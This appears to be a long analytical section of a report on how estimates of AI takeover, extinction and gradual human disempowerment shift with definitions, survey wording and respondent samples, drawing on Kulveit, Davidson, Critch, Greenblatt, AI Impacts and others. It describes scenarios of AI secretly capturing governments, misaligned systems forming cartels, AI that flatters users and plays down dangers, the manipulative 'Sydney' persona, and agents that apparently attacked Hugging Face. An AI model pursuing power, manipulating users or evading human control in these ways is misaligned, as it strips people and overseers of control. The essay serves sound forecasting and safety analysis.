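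Kulveit and colleagues also make a less familiar argument about culture. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to each other could keep such a belief alive. An early example they mention is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies would also behave like Sydney when given a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could reproduce it easily.

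People might see this happening and still find it hard to stop. A company that insists on human decisions may lose to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind its rivals. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion. If the government responds by taxing AI and giving everyone an income, citizens come to depend for that income on a government that no longer needs their taxes or labor.

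The warning signs might also be misleading. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. Until shortly before the collapse, people who looked only at their pay might conclude that automation was going well.

A probability of "disempowerment" could cover two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence over the economy and government shrinks, but they stay rich and may become richer, so it might look like prosperity. In absolute disempowerment, people can't obtain basic necessities, perhaps because automated businesses outbid them for land and energy, and this could lead to extinction.

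Other writers have blurred this distinction. *Position* (2026), which proposes a "token tax" on AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments don't need their labour. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are rich countries. They are better examples of relative disempowerment, since their governments give many citizens a comfortable life but little say in how the country is run.

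The shift may begin well before AI can do whole jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but the AI steers their work away from what people value, the economy could start to drift away from those values while humans still work in it.

The argument for gradual disempowerment depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds this assumption throughout the literature. A forecaster who expects progress to stall before AI can replace most workers should give gradual disempowerment a low probability, even if the rest of the argument is convincing.

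### Would aligned AI warn people in time?

The main objection is that people with trustworthy AI systems could ask them what was going wrong. Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, points out that a few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. If alignment has succeeded, truthful AI advisers could tell these people that they will lose power if they stay on their present course. They would have strong reasons to listen, and there are few enough of them to reach an agreement.

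Davidson also doubts that humans would lose control of the economy. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own companies and receive the profits from AI labour. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to humans. *How to Count AIs* similarly argues that if AI ran companies for human owners, the owners wouldn't naturally let it spend company money on its own goals.

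Davidson accepts that most people could lose their influence in this way, because few own much capital, but he doubts that everyone would. He guesses that if alignment succeeds, scenarios in which all humans lose power are about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power among humans or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He puts AI takeover at roughly 10%, which would imply about 1% for these scenarios, though he didn't do this calculation.

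Kulveit replied that people who are formally in charge may not have real control. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend it. AI systems that work for a government might likewise be loyal to the institution rather than to the president or minister who nominally directs them, and these leaders would approve decisions they hadn't really made.

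A reader objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I after a civil war, James II lost his throne in a revolt, and later kings gave up their remaining powers knowing what had happened to others. To this reader, the history looks more like a violent takeover in a few countries followed by surrender in the rest. The reader saw a closer parallel in some aristocrats who read arguments for giving the people more power and were sincerely persuaded. AI systems that produce most of what people read might persuade people in the same way.

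Property may also protect people less than it does now. Someone who loses their savings today can usually go back to work. If nobody could earn a wage, a single confiscation or bad investment could leave a person with nothing, so people would depend on governments continuing to enforce property rights.

One of Kulveit's co-authors replied that even a leader whose AI advisers are completely honest might knowingly accept a deal in which he stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI then does as it pleases. Leaders who take such a deal gain an advantage in the meantime, which pressures more patient rivals to do the same. Another reply was that an honest AI might tell people they need to reform their government radically, but then refuse to help because its developer had trained it not to do anything that could destabilise a state.

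Davidson himself tried to strengthen the argument by considering what customers want. Companies might sell AI systems that flatter their users and play down distant dangers, because most people would rather not hear about them. A minority would pay for truthful AI, but their share of the world's wealth would shrink if they were also more reluctant to hand things over to machines. He found this version more convincing than he had expected, but still much less worrying than AI systems that seek power.

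These replies show that good advice might not be enough, but they don't show that every powerful person would ignore it. The argument that most people would lose influence is much stronger, and Davidson largely agrees with it. A forecaster who asks whether "humans" will lose power should therefore say whether humans would still count as having power if only a few of them ruled.

A commenter on Kulveit and colleagues' work put the chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or loss of democracy at around 40%. They put the chance of a direct takeover by scheming AI at about 10%, after allowing for safeguards. The 40% isn't an estimate of AI takeover, because part of it must come from futures in which humans rule, but it shows how much an estimate can rise when the event doesn't have to be a deliberate seizure of power.

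Adding a probability of gradual disempowerment to one of sudden takeover can also count some futures twice. One co-author said he was interested in gradual disempowerment partly because he thinks it makes takeover more likely. A society that has handed its army and economy to AI systems would be easier for misaligned systems to seize.

### Critch's 35% and 50%

Critch (2024), in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, considers human extinction more likely to come from gradually ceding control to AGI than from losing control of an early system. He gives a 35% chance that people will lose control of one of the first AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. He gives a further 50% chance that humanity will survive that stage but gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result, from pollution, resource depletion, war or some combination of them.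 He treats these outcomes as mutually exclusive, so the total chance of extinction is 85%.

That makes the gradual route more dangerous than it first appears. Critch gives humanity a 65% chance of surviving the early loss of control, and a 50% chance of surviving it but dying out later. His estimates therefore imply that if humanity survives the first stage, it still has about a 77% chance of extinction, more than double the 35% chance in the first stage.

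He expects extinction to become inevitable years before everyone is dead. For the early loss of control, he puts 80% of the probability, or 28 percentage points, before 2030, with all humans dead before 2040. For the gradual route, he puts 80% of the probability, or 40 percentage points, between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050.

| By | Extinction has become inevitable | Everyone is dead |
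|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 28% | No figure given |
| 2040 | At least 68% | At least 28% |
| 2050 | At least 68% | At least 68% |

The remaining 17 percentage points fall outside the periods Critch names, so most of the table gives minimums. He told a reader he put the chance of everyone being dead by 2050 at about 85%, so he must expect nearly all of the remainder to happen by then. With a deadline of 2040, his estimate could be 28% or 68%, depending on whether the forecast is about the deaths or the point of no return.

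His argument for the gradual route starts with the industries that machines need to build and maintain more machines, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight. Once AI can run all of them, they can keep going without people. Health care, farming, education and entertainment serve humans, and he expects them to decline unless people make a lasting effort to protect them.

He thinks 1–10% of people would accept this, and that accepting it would give them power until they died too. Some might care only about their own goals, some might dislike humanity, and others might see AI as its rightful successor. Their AI systems could be perfectly obedient, so solving alignment wouldn't remove the danger.

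Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are comfortable with causing human extinction in the service of other goals. These conversations are weak evidence for a 50% chance of extinction, because people may say things they would never act on. Even if his estimate is right, the argument holds only if that minority outcompetes everyone else, including governments that could regulate or seize its factories.

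Davidson and Critch disagree about what would happen as well as about what "takeover" means. Some of Critch's gradual scenarios would at first look to Davidson like a concentration of power among humans, since a minority is getting stronger. But Critch expects that minority to die as well, while Davidson thinks powerful people would notice the danger and protect themselves.

Critch's 85% is also a poor figure to quote for AI takeover. It leaves out takeovers that people survive, and 50 of its 85 percentage points come from a process that some people willingly support. Someone who counts only seizures of power by misaligned AI would have to exclude much, perhaps all, of those 50 points.

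### Power gained through honest trade

Greenblatt puts the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at around 40%. In an online discussion of that figure, he said he counts cases where most people would reasonably consider the way AI systems gained their resources illegitimate. Such a takeover needn't involve violence. AI systems might capture governments through careful planning, in ways that citizens and leaders would strongly object to if they understood what was happening. Many people might survive and keep some resources.

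As in his estimate of deaths, he excludes power gained through honest trade, even if humans end up with almost nothing. For example, people might build AI systems they know are misaligned and pay them to work. If those systems formed a cartel instead of undercutting each other's wages, they could eventually own most of the world's resources without cheating anyone.

A commenter who questioned him thought this missed the most likely outcome. The commenter put extinction at 15–30% and gave perhaps 90% of the remainder to permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but AI systems keep nearly all the resources within reach. Those estimates make permanent disempowerment 63–77% likely and leave 7–9% for anything better.

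The commenter's test is whether individual humans end up with at least a star each, or equivalent computing power. How the AI systems got everything else doesn't matter, because an AI economy far more capable than humans could achieve almost any result legally. An outcome in which people keep their homes, savings and legal rights could still fail this test.

| Future | In Greenblatt's 40%? | How the commenter would class it |
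|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI seizes power and kills everyone | Yes | Extinction |
| Misaligned AI secretly captures governments, and people survive with very little | Yes | Permanent disempowerment |
| AI systems earn nearly everything through honest trade | No | Permanent disempowerment |
| People knowingly appoint AI systems as their successors and keep very little | No | Permanent disempowerment |
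| AI systems seize most of the galaxy, but every person gets a star | Yes, if they took effectively all power | Neither |

The size of the gap depends partly on one's standards. Another participant in the discussion wouldn't consider it a tragedy if AI used 90% of the galaxy for alien purposes and the other 10% went to human flourishing. That participant also thought an outcome in the middle was unlikely, because AI systems that cared enough to keep people alive would probably give them much more. The commenter replied that AI systems wouldn't hand over even 1% just because humans were there first.

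Changing the definition would affect the two estimates very differently. If the commenter counted only illegitimate seizures, much of the 63–77% might disappear, since it includes futures in which AI systems obey the law and are fairly well aligned. If Greenblatt included honest trade, his 40% would rise only a little, because he expects that humans would lose power to AI only through a misaligned takeover or by choosing AI successors. He considers other routes possible but too unlikely to change how he talks about the risk.

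Another comment, on Yudkowsky's arguments, uses "takeover" itself in the wider sense. Its writer gives AI takeover a 95% chance if anyone builds superintelligence soon, but puts the chance of everyone dying in a takeover at 10–30%. Most of the 95% is permanent disempowerment. Comparing the 95% with Greenblatt's 40% would be misleading, because the 95% is conditional on superintelligence being built soon and includes takeovers regardless of how the AI systems gain power.

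Greenblatt's test is hard to apply if AI systems change what people want. Companies already use advertising and lobbying to win support for things that harm the public, and much of this is legal. Suppose AI systems produced most of the world's news and entertainment, and after twenty years people were happy to give them control. Those people might not object even if they understood everything that had happened, though they might have been horrified twenty years earlier. Whether this counts towards Greenblatt's 40% depends on whether the test uses their earlier or later views.

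## How much do survey answers depend on the wording?

Greenblatt could explain what he meant by "illegitimate" when a reader questioned him, but survey respondents rarely get to explain their answers. Anyone who quotes a survey result therefore has to work out from the question alone which event the respondents had in mind. AI Impacts has tested how much the wording matters by giving different versions of the same question to thousands of AI researchers.

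### Three wordings in one survey

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. Near the end of the survey, they asked for the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw one of three versions of this question, chosen at random.

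| What the question asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The control version has the highest median and mean, although it describes a narrower event than the general version. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so a person who assigns a 10% probability to the control version should assign at least 10% to the general version.

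Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody gave contradictory answers. But respondents were assigned at random, so the two groups should have had nearly the same mix of views. If every researcher would have answered both versions consistently, the average answer to the control question should have been no higher than the average answer to the general question, apart from luck. A rough calculation from the published spread of answers suggests that luck would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred surveys, so some researchers would probably have contradicted themselves if they had seen both versions. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 10% for the control question and 5% for the general question.

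One likely reason is that naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine. People often rate a specific scenario as more likely than the general event that includes it, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. But some respondents may have read the control question as conditional, asking how likely extinction is if people can't control advanced AI. A researcher who sees a 25% chance of losing control, and a 20% chance of extinction if that happens, could answer 20% to the conditional question and 5% to the general one without making a mistake. The published answers aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

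The inconsistency makes it risky to infer the answer to one question from the answer to another. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods points out that if the chance of catastrophe is 5% within a hundred years, it is presumably at least 5% over all time. That reasoning is sound for one person's beliefs, but applied to the control question it implies a general risk of at least 10%, and the researchers who answered the general question gave 5%.

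The doubling of the median also exaggerates the effect of the wording. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median tends to jump straight from 5% to 10%. Depending on the wording, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. Only the control version had a median of 10%, so it must be the version where that share passed half. A difference of at most 10 percentage points in the share was enough to double the median. The means differ by 3 percentage points, which is a better measure of the wording's effect.

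Grace and colleagues call the answers mostly consistent, which is fair for these three versions, but their survey has a larger discrepancy elsewhere. Earlier in the survey, they asked respondents to assume that machines will one day be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and then to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, and the mean was only 9%.

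That category seems at least as broad as extinction or equally severe disempowerment, and the question assumes that very capable AI exists, so one would expect a mean of 16% or more. Respondents probably gave lower answers because they had to divide 100% among several outcomes, including good and middling ones that a question about extinction doesn't bring to mind. Some researchers may also think that humanity could lose power permanently without the result being extremely bad. The change of format moved the mean by 7 points, more than any change among the three wordings.

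Wording affected dates even more. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047 and all occupations by 2116. These dates should have been close, because an occupation is roughly a collection of tasks.

The answers also depended on whether researchers were asked for a date or a probability. For the question about tasks, the answer was 17 years when they were asked when the chance would reach 50%. When they were asked for the chance within set numbers of years, the 50% point worked out to 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. A forecaster who uses only one format to estimate the risk within ten years could get a very different number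 from someone who uses the other.

### The most recent answers

AI Impacts asked researchers the questions again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question this time was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across all three versions, the mean was 18.2% among 1,489 respondents. About 51% of them gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

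The median for the general question doubled in 14 months, from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only 2 points. As with the control question in 2023, a fairly small group moving past 10% was probably enough to double the median. Comparing the general question's two medians therefore exaggerates the change, while comparing its new 10% with the old 10% for the control question hides it.

Answers varied far more between researchers than between wordings. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Hanania gives the quartiles from the December 2024 survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. These two groups are at least 25 times apart, while the wordings tested in 2023 moved the median by a factor of two at most. Part of the gap may still come from interpretation, since two people can read the same sentence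 and imagine different kinds of disempowerment. But plausible differences in how people read "extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" could explain a 25-fold gap only if the reader thinks severe disempowerment is much more likely than extinction.

About 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, down from 15% in 2023. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds respondents. The answers are also nearly two years old and predate the incidents of 2026.

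People who worry about AI might be more willing to answer a survey about it. To limit this, AI Impacts told invitees in 2023 only that the topic was the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. A more useful check is the median among researchers who had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which was also 5%. Committed worriers are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, although we still don't know what people who ignored the invitation think.

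Another complaint is that the question puts the idea of extinction into people's heads. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the 2023 survey for this kind of framing. The low dropout rate doesn't rule this out, because a respondent could finish the survey and still give a higher number than they would have thought of alone. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could write any answer. This shows that few researchers bring up the subject unprompted, but it doesn't contradict a median of 10%, because a person can believe in a one-in-ten chance of disaster and worry more about something that is already happening.

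An experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, gives stronger reason for caution. College graduates estimated the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence, and those who first saw the odds of other unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower. AI researchers have more practice with numbers and may be less easily swayed. In the 2023 survey, those who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates, which makes it less likely that more reflection would bring estimates close to zero. But AI Impacts hasn't reported running the same test on its respondents, so a median of 10% could still be quite sensitive to the examples people have in mind.

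### What counts as permanent disempowerment

Even specialists who have thought about these questions for years may read them differently, and their answers vary widely. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 14% to 50%, and all the answers fell between 5% and 95%.

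The summit question doesn't mention AI, so attendees could include nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in their estimates. One attendee thought killing literally everyone would be fairly hard, and attributed most of their probability to indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. AI Impacts also required disempowerment to be as severe as extinction, while the summit question required only that it be permanent.

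The attendees' comments show how much room this left for interpretation. One didn't count a future as human disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another counted only futures where humanity had lost control and few or none of its values survived. This excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many human values, even if AI systems made the decisions. A third put the chance of extinction at less than 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a much greater danger, but added that a future with disempowered humans might not be bad. Someone else wondered how much control most people have over their own time even today.

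Suppose, with invented numbers, that several attendees agree on a 5% chance of extinction, a 10% chance that AI systems take control and discard human values, and a 20% chance that people hand control to AI systems that preserve those values. An attendee who counts every permanent loss of control would answer 35%, while one who counts only outcomes where human values are lost would answer 15%. Their answers would differ by 20 points even though they agree on the probability of each outcome. That difference is more than half the interquartile range of the real answers.

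Nobody has measured how much of the actual spread arises this way. The organisers could have found out by asking for separate probabilities of extinction, unwanted loss of control and voluntary handover. Some real disagreement would remain, because some attendees expected people to keep control and others couldn't see how humans would control something far more capable than themselves.

The respondents were also an unusual group. One critic argued that the organisers had chosen guests who largely shared their outlook, and guessed that such people do perhaps 30% of the thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed groups that might be missing, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academics who study machine learning. An attendee replied that about half of those groups were decently represented. Other readers pointed out that people who doubt that AI is dangerous,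 or who expect powerful AI to take a long time, seldom become leaders in AI safety.

The critic also objected that memos available before the event could have influenced respondents. The memos urged more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 73% of respondents then said they wanted more resources for it. An organiser replied that attendees had voted for the most prominent memos and that many had probably completed the survey before reading them. This dispute matters mainly for the answers about resources, because a few memos are less likely to have greatly changed anyone's estimate of extinction or disempowerment.

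The summit attendees' mean is 16 percentage points above that of AI Impacts' researchers. The attendees' question described a looser outcome and included causes other than AI, which would both raise their mean, but its 2100 deadline would lower it. The surveys were also fourteen months apart. Differences between the respondents probably explain more of the gap than any of these factors. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study came from similar circles to the attendees. It gave a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, on a much stricter definition, which is far closer to the attendees' median than to the sceptics' 0.12%.

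### Smaller disasters and longer deadlines

The wordings so far describe roughly similar outcomes, but the Forecasting Research Institute has also asked its expert panel about disasters of very different sizes. In May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed 50 people or cost $100 billion. For an event that killed more than 10% of humanity by 2050, the median was between 1% and 5%, depending on how fast AI progressed.

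The same panel therefore judged the smaller event to be about 12 to 60 times as likely as the larger one by the same deadline. The smaller event is hardly evidence about takeover, since a faulty system could kill 50 people by causing a train crash. The larger event requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, which is more than 800 million people. Neither question requires AI systems to hold power afterwards.

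This difference comes almost entirely from the definitions, but the two estimates also rest on different assumptions. The 1% and 5% are conditional on slower and faster progress, respectively. If one expert gave those numbers for the slowest and fastest cases, their overall estimate would have to lie between them, closer to 5% if they thought fast progress was likely. Quoting only the 5%, without its condition, would make the expert sound more worried than they are.

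Even calling a survey answer a "probability" can be a mistake. In an earlier survey of the same panel, the institute asked experts what share of the panel would say that the state of AI in 2030 best matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert expected 23%. The institute's report presented this as a probability. The institute changed the wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the panel, pointed out that the experts had not been asked for a probability.

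Two experts could both predict 23% but disagree about how likely rapid progress is. One might feel sure that about a quarter of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, yet think rapid progress has almost no chance. The other might think it has a 23% chance, and expect every panellist to choose the rapid scenario if progress is that dramatic and none to choose it otherwise.

In its 2023 study, the institute broadened the outcome and extended the deadline together, and the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.12% to 30%. The same people answered both questions at about the same time, so differences in sample or date can't explain the rise.

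A simple calculation gives some idea of what the longer deadline might contribute. Suppose the sceptics had thought the risk of catastrophe was the same in every year. A 0.12% chance over the 77 years to 2100 would become about a 1.5% chance over a thousand years:

1 − (1 − 0.0012)^(1000/77) ≈ 1.5%

If the risk were constant over time, the deadline would explain very little of the rise to 30%, and most of it would come from counting milder harms. But the sceptics didn't expect a constant risk. Their median date for AI displacing humans was 2450, so they may have thought the danger would be far greater in later centuries, in which case the deadline would explain more of the rise.

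The same calculation doesn't fit the concerned group's answers. A constant risk that reached 20% by 2100 would reach about 94% within a thousand years, even before counting the milder harms, but their median for the broader question was only 40%. Most of them must have thought that the danger was concentrated in the near future and that humanity would be much safer if it survived. The longer deadline therefore added the centuries in which the sceptics thought AI might become powerful, whereas for the concerned group it added centuries in which the outcome would probably already be settled.

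Wording also affects how well a survey shows disagreement. Sceptics and concerned participants gave similar answers to the broader question, although nobody had changed their mind since answering the narrower one. The broader question combined many possible harms, so a sceptic could reach 30% by expecting AI to make life somewhat miserable in the distant future, while a concerned participant could reach 40% by expecting extinction soon.

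### When the respondents matter more

The table shows some of these questions alongside one asked of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, as described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

| Respondents | Outcome | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 study, sceptics | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse caused by AI | 2100 | 0.12% |
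| 2023 study, concerned group | The same | 2100 | 20% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | None | 10% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | As for the AI researchers, with the word "unimpeded" added | None | 40–60% |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because the wording is identical, yet the two groups' answers are very far apart. The groups disagreed about what would happen. Misreading is an unlikely cause, because the participants had spent weeks discussing each other's arguments.

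The Harvard researchers adapted their question from the general version in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The audience's mean was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers. The study lists possible reasons for the difference: the audience members had chosen to attend, they differed from AI researchers in other ways, the question and the answer format had changed, and more than two years had passed.

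The change in format can't account for much. Audience members chose a range of probabilities instead of writing a number, so answers of 41% and 59% both counted as 50%. But the median was in the 40–60% range, so at least half of the audience chose 40% or more. In December 2024, only 26% of AI researchers gave 25% or more. The audience would have been far more pessimistic than the researchers however the Harvard team had grouped the answers.

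The difference in dates is not enough to explain the 34-point gap either. AI researchers' mean answer rose by 2 points between the autumn of 2023 and the end of 2024. At that pace, it would have risen by about 4 points in two years or so. Opinion may have moved faster since then, especially after a year of rapid AI progress, but it would have had to move many times faster to account for the gap.

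The word "unimpeded" is harder to dismiss because it could have led people to imagine that nobody would slow or stop the development of AI. Their answers would then be conditional on that assumption. If regulation or an international agreement could prevent a catastrophe, people should give a catastrophe a higher probability when they assume there will be neither.

The size of the increase depends on how likely respondents think such restraint is. Suppose that AI researchers and the Harvard audience had the same beliefs, and that restraint always prevents catastrophe. To give 16.2% overall and 50.5% without restraint, they would have to put the chance of no restraint at 16.2/50.5, or about 32%, and the chance of restraint at about 68%. If restraint sometimes failed, the chance of restraint would have to be higher still. Few AI researchers are likely to have been that confident in 2023 that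 governments or companies would hold AI back.

Most of the gap therefore probably comes from who answered. People who spend an evening hearing about AI and human extinction probably already take the danger seriously. When AI Impacts randomly assigned different wordings in its survey, the mean changed by at most 5 points, while the Harvard audience was 34 points above the AI researchers. The Harvard team could have tested this by giving half of the audience the original question, without "unimpeded".

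The same word might explain much more of the difference between the Harvard audience and the summit attendees, whose mean was 34%. By the same calculation, believing that restraint had a one-in-three chance would raise 34% to about 50%. The comparison is rough because the summit question had a deadline and covered every cause. But it suggests that the Harvard audience may have been no more pessimistic about AI than people who work on existential risk, even though its average was 16 points higher.

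## How can a ten-year estimate be restated under another definition?

One person's estimate is easier to restate than a survey median, because the same person can supply the other numbers needed to convert it. In 2026 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote that the probability of AI takeover in the next ten years is "like 35%".

Shlegeris gave the number in an online discussion of the survey of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security. A commenter had asked him how long the step from a weak form of AGI to superintelligence would take, using definitions from the forecasting site Metaculus, and what unconditional probability he gave to human extinction within ten years. Shlegeris declined the first question because he worried that the answer would depend on fine details of the definitions. He answered the second with his probability of takeover, which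 he called the main reason he expects massive loss of life in the next decade. He also linked to Greenblatt's notes on fatalities after a takeover and said he mostly agreed with them.

Shlegeris didn't give the probability of extinction that the commenter wanted, and he didn't define takeover. The link suggests he meant Greenblatt's definition, which excludes human power grabs and power gained through honest trade. This is more likely because the two work together, but Shlegeris endorsed Greenblatt's view of the deaths without mentioning his definition. He also didn't say whether the takeover has to be complete within ten years or only unstoppable by then. The commenter had asked for an unconditional probability, so the 35% presumably allows for the chance that AI won't be capable enough in time.

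Shlegeris has also written that people in his circle, who work on transformative AI in the San Francisco Bay Area, tend to put the probability of takeover at 5–70%. He gave no deadline for that range, and his own estimate is near the middle of it.

### Other estimates for about ten years

Most people who give odds on an AI disaster don't specify a time period. Insiders usually talk about "p(doom)", which is shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). The term doesn't specify a date or an exact outcome. Verbal estimates are even harder to use. Some experts consider loss of control within "the next several years" implausible and others consider it likely, according to a passage from the *International AI Safety Report* in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*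 (2025). Converting these views into a ten-year percentage would mean guessing what each expert meant by "likely" and "several".

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He was replying to a former colleague who had just resigned in protest, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.

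In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. They asked for the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%.

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, gave about a one in a million chance that everyone would be dead in ten years. His window ended in 2032, according to *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, so the estimate is several years older than the others. *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* (Bouchard, 2025) puts the chance of anyone developing AGI before the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000. On that estimate, the chance of a takeover that requires AGI can be no higher by then.

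| Forecaster | Event | Window | Probability | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shlegeris | AI takeover | 2026 to 2036 | About 35% | No definition of takeover |
| National security practitioners | AI operates outside human control | 2026 to 2036 | 33% (median) | May include a slow loss of oversight |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | 2026 to 2036 | Over 10% | Doesn't require a takeover |
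| Bouchard | Someone develops AGI | Late 2025 to end of 2032 | Under 0.1% | Demanding definition of AGI |
| Achiam | Everyone is dead | Ten years, ending in 2032 | 0.0001% | Excludes deaths that are inevitable by 2032 but come later |

The practitioners' other answers suggest that they had a different event in mind from Shlegeris, even though their 33% is close to his 35%. Only 26% gave a probability of 10% or more to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over 10 million people before 2050, and a majority put the probability of extinction within 50 years below 1%. A practitioner who used the 33% to mean takeover, and who shared Greenblatt's view of what follows takeover, would have to put the probability of eventual extinction at about 8%.

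Most of the practitioners must therefore either expect AI systems to spare nearly everyone or have been thinking of something smaller than a takeover. The second explanation fits their comments better. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked about the top threats from advanced AI, 39% chose humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems. Several respondents described loss of control as a slow weakening of oversight, in which people lose their own skills and no longer know what they have handed over.

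The 33% is also a weak guide to the views of national security officials in general. The team invited 350 people through professional networks, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on a survey about it. The survey closed on 15 July, days before OpenAI learned that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so the answers may be out of date.

### From takeover to deaths

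Greenblatt guessed that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive and would have a 25% chance of causing extinction. If Shlegeris accepts both figures, his estimate implies:

35% × 50% = 17.5% of living people dead, in expectation

35% × 25% = 8.75%, or about 9%, for extinction through takeover

The 17.5% is the average share of people who die across all futures, including the 65% with no takeover. With about 8 billion people alive, that comes to 1.4 billion expected deaths. The figure is not the probability of any particular disaster.

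The 9% covers takeovers by 2036 that lead to human extinction, but Greenblatt counts an extinction if the last person dies within 300 years of the takeover, which could be as late as 2336. When the commenter asked about this, he replied that he imagined most of the deaths within a few years, while full extinction might take considerably longer. On these figures, the chance that a takeover kills everyone by 2036 is therefore at most 9%. It could be far lower, but only Shlegeris can say how much. He might also add something for extinction from other causes, since he called takeover the main danger but not the only one.

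Some of the expected deaths would also fall outside the ten years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a takeover is equally likely at any time in the decade and that the deaths come three years after it. Only takeovers in the first seven years would then cause deaths by 2036, so the expected toll by that date would fall from 17.5% to about 12% of the population.

"Mostly" is also imprecise. If Shlegeris put the chance of extinction after a takeover at 15%, the restated estimate would be about 5%, and at 40% it would be 14%. He might have good reason to go above Greenblatt's 25%. Greenblatt thinks weaker AI systems would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, and his figures cover takeovers at any date, whereas Shlegeris's 35% covers only the next ten years. If systems that take over earlier tend to be weaker, takeovers in that period should be deadlier than the average across all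 dates that Greenblatt estimates.

### Adding human power grabs

Shlegeris gave no separate number for people who seize power with obedient AI. The best-known figure is Davidson's guess of 10% over the next 30 years. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of getting through ten years without a coup would be the cube root of the chance of getting through thirty:

1 − 0.9^(1/3) ≈ 3.5%

The chance of an AI takeover or a coup is then lowest, at 35%, if coups happen only in futures that also have an AI takeover, and highest, at 38.5%, if the two never happen together. If they are independent, it is 1 − (0.65 × 0.965), or about 37%.

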